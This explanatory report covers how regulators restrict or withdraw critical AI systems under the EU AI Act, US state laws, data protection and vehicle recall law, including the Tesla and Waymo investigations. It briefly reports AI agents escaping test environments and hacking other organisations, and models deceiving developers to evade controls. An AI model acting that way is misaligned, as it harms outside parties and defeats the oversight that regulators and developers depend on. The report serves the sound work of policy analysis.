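# How regulators enforce safety findings against economically or militarily critical AI systems

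## What a safety finding is and what makes an AI system critical

Enforcing an AI safety finding means turning evidence that an AI system is dangerous into a change in how people build, sell or use it. When a laboratory finds lead in a toy's paint, an authority orders shops to stop selling it, and the shops sell other toys. AI systems can be harder to remove than most products because banks, public services and armed forces increasingly build their work around them, and an order to switch one off can itself do damage.

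### Where findings come from

A safety finding is a documented conclusion, from a test, incident or investigation, that a system poses an unacceptable risk or breaks a safety rule. Calling a risk unacceptable requires both measuring it and judging how much is too much. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but the definition sets no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) distinguishes risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no public body has settled a comparable figure for AI,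 and that companies and AI safety organisations have set their own tolerances instead. Their account of the motives is open to dispute, but without a settled threshold, a developer can accept the data behind a finding and still deny that the risk is too high.

Many findings begin with tests before release. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a model behave harmfully. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that every major laboratory now publishes such evaluations and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence. But testers can only look for failures that somebody has thought of, and others appear in real use.

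*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main legal definitions of a reportable AI incident. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report the rest. California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. It gives developers fifteen days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

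Most of these duties begin only after someone is harmed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes the resulting gap, in which a developer may see its model help a user with a chemical or biological weapon and never learn what the user did next. The only clear exception it identifies is a clause in SB 53 about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write down, before release, their argument that a system does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, reportable within 24 hours, even if no one had been hurt.

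Users, auditors and outside researchers supply findings that the developer's own monitoring misses. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Public databases collect such reports along with press coverage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a higher raw count for one system may reflect wider use rather than greater harm. The same paper notes that in May 2026 most of the world's AI deployments still fell outside any incident reporting scheme.

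An investigation tries to establish why something happened. Investigators need logs of what users asked and what the system did, and company records of who changed a safeguard and who approved the change. If nobody kept these records, the finding may establish only that a harm occurred.

### How strong a finding is

A single reproduced failure proves that a system can do something. It proves little about how often. A clean test has the opposite weakness, because a system that fails rarely will usually pass. If a model gives a harmful answer at a rate *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent prompts without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Kaur works this out for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests:

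| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to push that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Zero harmful answers in 520 therefore shows only that, with 95% confidence, the rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This is useful for common failures. If an official wants to know whether a model fails once in 100 prompts or half as often, 520 answers without a failure are stronger evidence than one observed failure, by a factor of 1.4. For failure rates below roughly 1 in 750, the single failure is stronger evidence. The rare, catastrophic harms that worry governments most may lie in that lower range, though Kaur notes that their true rates are contested and largely unmeasured.

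Even when a failure can be reproduced, its value as evidence depends on how the testers produced it. A jailbreak, for example, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In Kaur's illustrative figures, a jailbreak that works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones is informative because, if it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop ninefold. One that works equally well on both kinds doesn't help an official tell them apart. A regulator planning to act against one product should want to know whether the same attack works on its competitors.

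A measured failure rate is the most useful kind of finding and the hardest to get. The rate depends on what the testers counted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts for Claude 2, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur shows that the published figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience. Test prompts may also differ greatly from real use, and a low failure rate in testing does not put an upper limit on the rate in real use without a further assumption linking the two.

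The other obstacle is the cost of testing, but methods are improving. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measure how safety training shifts a model's word probabilities. They adjust that shift to raise the failure rate until failures are easy to count, then extrapolate back to the original model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs and an inexpensive unlabelled scan, they estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. They tested only versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B, and the method needs access to token probabilities, which an outside tester may not have.

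How much evidence is enough depends on the consequences of being wrong. In Kaur's example, a regulator who starts from even odds and treats an unsafe release as a hundred times worse than a needless delay should ask for 915 prompts without a failure if the feared failure rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

### Who can act on a finding

Product regulators have the broadest reach over products on sale. Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work. An order to a provider can affect every customer, while an order to a deployer may affect a single hospital or bank.

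A procurement office controls only what its government buys. It can refuse a system that remains lawful for everyone else, and if the government is a large customer, losing its business may hurt the company more than a fine. Military authorities decide what their forces may operate, often under separate rules. When somebody brings a case, courts can order a company to stop or strike down a regulator's order as unlawful. Legislatures work more slowly, but they can change the rules that bind all these bodies, including which systems the law covers.

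### What makes a system critical

A critical system is one whose sudden withdrawal would do serious harm to an economy, a public service or a military operation. This differs from the engineering term "safety-critical", which describes systems whose failure can injure people. An AI system can be both critical and safety-critical.

Governments already have tests for dependence, written for power companies, banks and their suppliers. The CER directive's *Article 7 Significant disruptive effect* (2022), part of an EU law on the resilience of essential services, lists six criteria: the number of users, the other sectors that rely on the service, the degree and duration of harm from an interruption, market share, the area affected, and the alternatives available. Financial regulators use a shorter list for technology suppliers. They based the first designations of critical suppliers on systemic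 importance, support for critical functions and how easily customers could replace the service, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

A company's size is a poor guide to how critical it is. *Systemically Important Technology*, a law review article, draws on a RAND model of how losses spread between American firms. A 1% shock to Amazon's revenue produced the largest loss, $77 billion, but GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, ranked first when losses were measured relative to revenue. The dollar figures are rough because the model traced only certain disclosed business links, but the ranking shows how much can depend on a company few people would think of as a giant.

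How long a disruption lasts matters as much as how many users it affects. In October 2026 a Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours. Both ended when service was restored, but a withdrawal order lasts until the developer repairs the system or the users replace it. Replacing it can require new contracts, new testing and retrained staff.

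The effect of an order also depends on whether it targets a model, its developer or the infrastructure they rely on. A model is the trained program, and one model may be part of many other companies' products. If an older version or a competitor's model can do the same work, losing the model may cause little disruption, even if its developer is very large. Action against the developer has a wider effect because it can cut off all the company's models, along with updates and support. Models and developers both depend on infrastructure, which includes data centres, cloud services and electricity. An infrastructure failure can stop several developers' models at once, as well as many services unrelated to AI.

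Financial regulators have so far concentrated on infrastructure. The EU's list of 19 critical suppliers includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Britain's first four, named in July 2026, are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Mondaq, *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026). Specialist AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI were still absent from the EU list in December 2026, though Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected one to join "sooner rather than later" (Reuters, *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*). Designation brings closer supervision of a supplier's reliability but does not settle what should happen when the supplier's product turns out to be dangerous.

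### From a request for information to withdrawal

If a test shows that an AI assistant hospitals use to sort emergency patients underrates the urgency of some heart attacks, the regulator's mildest response is an information request for the developer's test records and incident logs. A corrective order goes further and sets a deadline for the developer to fix the fault. A restriction limits how the assistant may be used, for instance by barring it from chest pain cases or requiring a nurse to check each one.

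Suspension stops the use of a system until the developer meets some condition. The best-known AI example is the 2026 US suspension of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Withdrawal removes the system permanently. The EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly, for measures that stop further supply, and uses "recall" for measures that reach copies customers already have. Under the Act's definitions, the hospitals would keep the assistant after a withdrawal but lose it after a recall.

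### How a system stays in use despite a finding

The assistant may also carry on as before, and there are four ways this can happen lawfully.

An exclusion is a clause that puts a class of systems or uses entirely outside a law. For example, if a building code excludes garden sheds, inspectors cannot enforce it against a shed, even an unsafe one.

Derogations and waivers both release someone from a rule that applies to them. A derogation is written into the law itself and allows departures from one of its requirements for stated reasons, usually for a limited time. For example, a town might ban building work at night but allow emergency repairs to a burst water main. A waiver is an official's decision to release a particular system or user, such as a fire officer's letter excusing one old theatre from the rule on stair width. According to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps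 Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, US federal agencies must follow minimum safety practices for their high-impact AI systems unless the agency's chief AI officer waives one or more of them. The agency must publish the waiver and report it to the White House budget office.

Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to use a power it has, as when a police officer notices a broken tail light and lets the car drive on. It is the hardest of the four to study because it may leave no documents.

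Risk acceptance is a named official's formal decision to operate a system despite a known, unresolved hazard. A Pentagon rule quoted in slides from the National Defense Industrial Association, NDIA (2014), required an official to sign before anyone was exposed to a known hazard, with more senior officials signing for greater risks. The military standard reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document* requires officials to accept the risk again if experience in the field shows it to be higher or lower than previously thought.

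None of these routes is improper in itself, because withdrawing a system can also hurt people. If the hospitals keep the sorting assistant, some patients with heart attacks will wait too long. If a regulator switches it off overnight and the hospitals no longer have enough nurses trained to sort patients by hand, other patients will wait too long, and this will continue until the hospitals find a replacement. The harm caused by withdrawal is called the disruption cost. An official has to weigh it against the risk in the finding, often with only a rough estimate of either.

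## The legal powers to restrict or withdraw an AI system

An official who decides that an AI system's risk outweighs the disruption of restricting or withdrawing it still needs a legal power to act. The EU AI Act contains the most detailed set of these powers and divides them between national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, which rely mainly on disclosure, reporting and fines. Older laws on privacy, consumer protection and medical products sometimes offer a quicker way to stop a system.

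### From a national finding to an EU-wide ban

The EU procedure for an ordinary AI system begins in one member state. Article 79 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires a market surveillance authority to evaluate a system when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. EU product law counts a risk only if it exceeds what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's intended use, so the authority must first judge how much risk is tolerable. It then checks whether the system complies with the Act. Article 79 sets no deadline for completing the evaluation.

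If the authority finds a breach, it must order the company to correct the system, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law sets a shorter limit. The company has to correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, including those outside the country that gave the order. If the company fails to do so, the authority must take "all appropriate provisional measures" to ban or restrict the system on its national market, or to withdraw or recall it. The authority decides which measures are appropriate, so one worried about disruption could choose a restriction over a ban.

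At this stage the ban covers one country. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, giving its grounds. The amended Article 79 lists four possible grounds: a prohibited practice, a high-risk system's failure to meet its requirements, a defect in the technical standards the company followed, and a breach of the transparency rules. The other states and the Commission have three months to object. If none of them objects, the law treats the ban as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the system too.

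An objection sends the case to the Commission. Article 81 gives it six months from the original notification to decide whether the ban was justified. If the ban was justified, every member state must restrict the system, and if not, the first state must lift its ban. For prohibited practices, states have only 30 days to object and the Commission has 60 days to decide. Neither article suspends the original ban during the dispute, so the system stays off the first state's market while the objection delays restrictions in other countries.

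A company might also avoid the strictest rules by classifying its own system as low-risk. Article 80 lets an authority check that classification and, if it was wrong, require the company to meet the high-risk rules. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. An AI system could easily be in this position, since the required tests may miss a rare fault. The authority must require the company to remove the risk within a set period. But Article 82, unlike Article 79, does not provide for a ban if the company refuses. It also sets no fixed deadline for the Commission to review the case.

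Since July 2026, Article 75 has made the AI Office, rather than national authorities, the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot sold by the model's developer. Products that fall under separate EU safety laws are an exception. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to agree or explain why it won't. Article 75a lets the Office's inspectors enter business premises, copy records and question staff.

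### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Commission's strongest powers over models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most capable models that could spread widely through the products built on them. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, which may be before training ends.

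The Commission can begin by asking for documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model after consulting a board of member state representatives. Commission Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out the procedure, allows testers to ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. This can include the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests.

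Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a systemic risk must rest on an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it does not require proof of a breach. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

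The legal force of a "request" is debatable. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reads Article 93 as a power to require these steps. Article 101 supports that reading, because it lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to carry out a requested measure up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. This is a strong incentive to comply, but it does not take a model off the market, and a company that expected to lose more by withdrawing its model might prefer to pay and appeal. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

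Fines also take time. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and it has five years from the conduct to impose a penalty. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act.

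This is the closest the Commission comes to a power of immediate suspension, and a provider might contest it in court. The regulation rests on two provisions of the Act that authorise detailed rules for evaluations and fining proceedings but do not mention interim bans. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to seek a model's withdrawal, and that urgent cases need a faster version of the same power.

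### What applies in December 2026, and what the Commission has used

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the implementing regulation followed on 10 August. National authorities can also use the Article 79 procedure, but so far they have few rules to enforce with it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, a national ban under Article 79 will usually have to be based on a prohibited practice or a breach of the transparency rules.

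On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a company as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The same day, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to send Apple, Google and Meta questions about such apps on their services.

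Member states were also slow to set up their part of the system. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. No national authority appears to have banned a system under Article 79 so far.

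The Commission first used its power to request information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests dealt with safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, notes that the AI Office headed the requests "Simple request for information". The heading may mislead, because Article 91 obliges a provider to answer.

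In October, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information and said officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has announced no fine, interim ban or request to withdraw a model.

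The European Commission and some members of the European Parliament disagree on whether the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that escape control during testing. Four members, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that it does not cover research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replies in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Commission can enforce the rules from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources say the dispute could be avoided by treating the escapes as failures by the companies to meet their duty to assess risk. If the four members are right, the Commission may be unable to act on a safety finding made before release until the model goes on sale.

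Enforcement also depends on staff and access. The AI Office has around 125 employees, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders, and that an EU official thought this could happen again. A fine for refusing access does little if the provider's own government has forbidden it to share the model.

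The European Commission plans to begin with technical discussions with providers rather than its harshest tools. Its help site for the Act calls these discussions the AI Office's "first tool of choice". They are a sensible way to get a fault fixed if the provider cooperates, and they leave less of a public record than a formal order would.

### State laws on frontier developers in the United States

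The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, and the states that have legislated for frontier models chose a lighter approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within the 15-day or 24-hour limits described earlier. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

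SB 53 doesn't give any official the power to order a model off the market, but it does allow a fine if a developer breaks its own published framework. A developer that promises in its framework to stop offering a model above some level of risk, and then keeps offering it, has broken the law. However, the developer writes the framework and can choose how much to promise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments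 that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar in design but adds independent audits, which may find a weakness before it hurts anyone. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits of large frontier developers every year, starting in 2028.

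The federal government could still override all of these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed agencies to look for federal funds they could withhold from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the Constitution or an existing federal law already overrides it. In late 2026 SB 53 was still in force, and New York had opened registration for the developers its law covers.

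### What older and broader laws add

A regulator can sometimes stop an AI system without an AI law. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a national authority can limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A ban on processing users' data would stop a chatbot from serving them.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, within days of a leak of user data. It cited the leak, the lack of a clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and the absence of age checks. It did not have to show that the model's answers were dangerous. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

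In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. Two days after announcing its questions, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but its website remained reachable for a time. When a company denies a regulator's authority, the regulator may need app stores and internet providers to enforce a ban.

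Both orders show that regulators can stop an AI service quickly, but they are weaker evidence about critical systems because few essential services depended on either chatbot. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy acted, and DeepSeek's chatbot had only just become popular. The power also covers only the handling of personal data, so an authority could not use it if its only complaint was that a model gave dangerous medical advice.

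Regulators can use consumer protection law to restrict faulty AI systems. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years, but the ban did not apply to other shops. Laws for particular products go further and allow recalls of unsafe vehicles and medical devices.

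Emergency and national security powers are even broader. The US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in 2026 relied on export controls, which were not written for AI safety. Orders under such powers can take effect within hours, but they are usually subject to fewer rules about evidence and about when they must end.

### A flaw in a model that thousands of hospitals use

Suppose several thousand hospitals use an American developer's general-purpose model, which independent software companies have built into assistants that sort emergency patients, like the one described earlier. In December 2026 a Dutch hospital discovers that its assistant often underrates heart attacks in women, and other hospitals reproduce the result.

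The Dutch market surveillance authority would immediately have difficulty using the AI Act against the assistant. The Act lists emergency patient sorting as a high-risk use, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so the authority could evaluate the assistant and still be unable to find the breach that Article 79 requires. Its best option would probably be EU medical device law, which already lets national regulators restrict or withdraw a device that presents an unacceptable risk. That law applies only if the assistant counts as a medical device, which depends largely on the purpose its maker has declared.

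Once the high-risk rules apply, the Dutch authority could complete the AI Act procedure, but not quickly. The fault lies in the model, and the software company may not know how the developer trained or tested it. If the authority could not get that information itself, it could ask the AI Office, which would have up to 30 days to supply what it considered relevant. After finding a breach, the authority could give the software company up to 15 working days to correct the assistant, which might be enough time to prepare a warning to staff but not to retrain and retest the model.

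If the company missed the deadline, the Netherlands could ban the assistant. Other countries might object, particularly those whose hospitals relied on it most. The Commission would then have six months from the notification to decide, so nearly seven months could pass between the finding and a decision binding every member state. During that time, Dutch hospitals would be disrupted, and hospitals elsewhere might keep using the faulty assistant. Each company's assistant would also need a separate procedure, even though they all shared the same fault.

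The Commission could act more directly, against the model itself, in December 2026. The AI Office could demand the developer's test records, consult the board and run its own evaluation. An interim ban would be faster, but it requires apparent evidence of a breach, and a dangerous error is not in itself a breach. The Commission would have to show, for example, that the developer had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. This could be difficult if the developer had worked carefully and still missed the fault. A full withdrawal would also take the model away from banks, schools and every other customer, so the Commission would be more likely to request a narrow measure, such as a block on using the model to sort patients with chest pain.

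New York's RAISE Act would not apply until January 2027, and even then it would probably not help. It shares SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers stolen or altered model weights that lead to injury, a loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain kinds of deception by a model. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An assistant's repeated misjudgment of heart attacks across hospitals fits none of these categories, however many people die. The developer might therefore have no duty to report the fault, and the attorney general might have no violation to punish.

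Officials in New York would have to turn to health law. The state's health commissioner can order a person or organisation to immediately stop an activity that endangers public health, and must offer a hearing within 15 days. An order to hospitals could therefore take effect on the day of the finding, though only within the state. The federal Food and Drug Administration can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a medical device that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, and to tell hospitals to stop using it. As in Europe, this power would apply only if the assistant counted as a device. Either order could take effect much faster than action under the AI laws.

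## Vehicle automation: remedies that keep the system running

Regulators have probably had more practice with cars that steer and brake themselves than with any other AI product. Their usual remedy leaves the car on the road. Under US law, a vehicle recall requires the manufacturer to fix a defect free of charge. The owner normally keeps the car, so "recall" has a milder meaning here than in the EU AI Act. If the defect is in software, the manufacturer can often send the fix over the internet.

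Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot need a human who watches the road and can take over at any moment, while Waymo's robotaxis have nobody at the wheel. With driver assistance, investigators look at both how the car drives and whether it keeps its driver alert.

### From complaint to recall

Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, does not approve car models before they go on sale. It looks for faults afterwards in drivers' complaints, press coverage and the reports that companies must file on certain crashes involving automated systems.

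If these suggest a defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for records. The next stage is an engineering analysis, in which investigators study the crashes more closely and may test vehicles themselves. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, moving to this stage means NHTSA thinks the problem may be real and significant. Drivers can keep using the system during both stages.

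The law requires a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA can order a recall and defend the order in court, but it rarely has to. Usually it shows the manufacturer its evidence, and the manufacturer files the recall itself. The manufacturer also designs the remedy, which NHTSA does not have to approve first. If crashes continue, the agency can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy works.

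### The Autopilot recall

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) puts the initial scope at about 765,000 vehicles and 11 crashes. Investigators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

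Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023, after two months of meetings. Its update enlarged the warnings on some models and added checks on the driver's attention just after Autopilot came on. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a simpler way to switch the system on, to prevent confusion about which functions were active. The update still let drivers use Autopilot away from highways, which had concerned NHTSA, but it required more attention near traffic lights and similar controls.

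By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled vehicles, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

It is much less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024 and gave its reasons in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The agency had already found 20 crashes in cars with the update installed. In nine, the car hit something in its path; in six, it lost grip; and in five, the driver accidentally cancelled the automated steering while cruise control stayed on. When NHTSA's engineers obscured the camera, they found that warnings began no differently in cars with the update than in cars without it. The simpler switch was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while moving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks after releasing it.

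The test result is stronger evidence than the crash count. With two million cars on the road, some would have crashed even if the update had prevented most accidents. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which would let it compare crash rates. More than two and a half years after opening the query, the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

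### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles city streets and junctions, but a driver must still supervise it. NHTSA has two main open investigations into it.

The older investigation examines whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026 on the basis of nine crashes, one of them fatal. It now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that Tesla said an update would have prevented three of the nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes only that the update "may have affected" three. Even on Tesla's account, the update would probably not have helped in the other six.

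The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla told investigators that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying them consistently. In July, NHTSA was still asking, in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which cars had a feature that Tesla had publicly described as a solution to glare. It also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun removing radar from its driving system in 2021.

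The other investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. When the investigation opened in October 2025, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, and estimated that 2,882,566 vehicles had the system. Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there, but this is little evidence of how FSD handles red lights elsewhere.

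Neither investigation appears to have led to a recall yet. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, though Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed the system was active.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses illegally. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to a letter from the district reported by The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop running at times when children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused because it believed its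 latest fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. As a result, the software classified some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on. Waymo had already corrected all 3,067 affected vehicles, between 5 and 17 November, when it filed the recall on 10 December.

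The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while children were still boarding. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, counts six vehicles that passed the bus, five of them not Waymo's.

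On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the known violations happened after the company reported the fix complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a citation depends on someone recording the violation and the period includes the summer holidays.

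Human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's thousands of school bus violations, according to School Bus Fleet, but they also drive far more cars than Waymo operates. To know who is more dangerous, a regulator would need the rate of violations per encounter with a school bus. If Waymo's cars have a lower rate than human drivers, taking Waymo's cars off the road at school times could make the streets slightly more dangerous.

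### What a software recall leaves unproven

A software recall can reach a whole fleet quickly and with little disruption. Waymo updated its fleet in 12 days, and nobody had to give up a car. But a high completion rate shows only that the manufacturer delivered the update.

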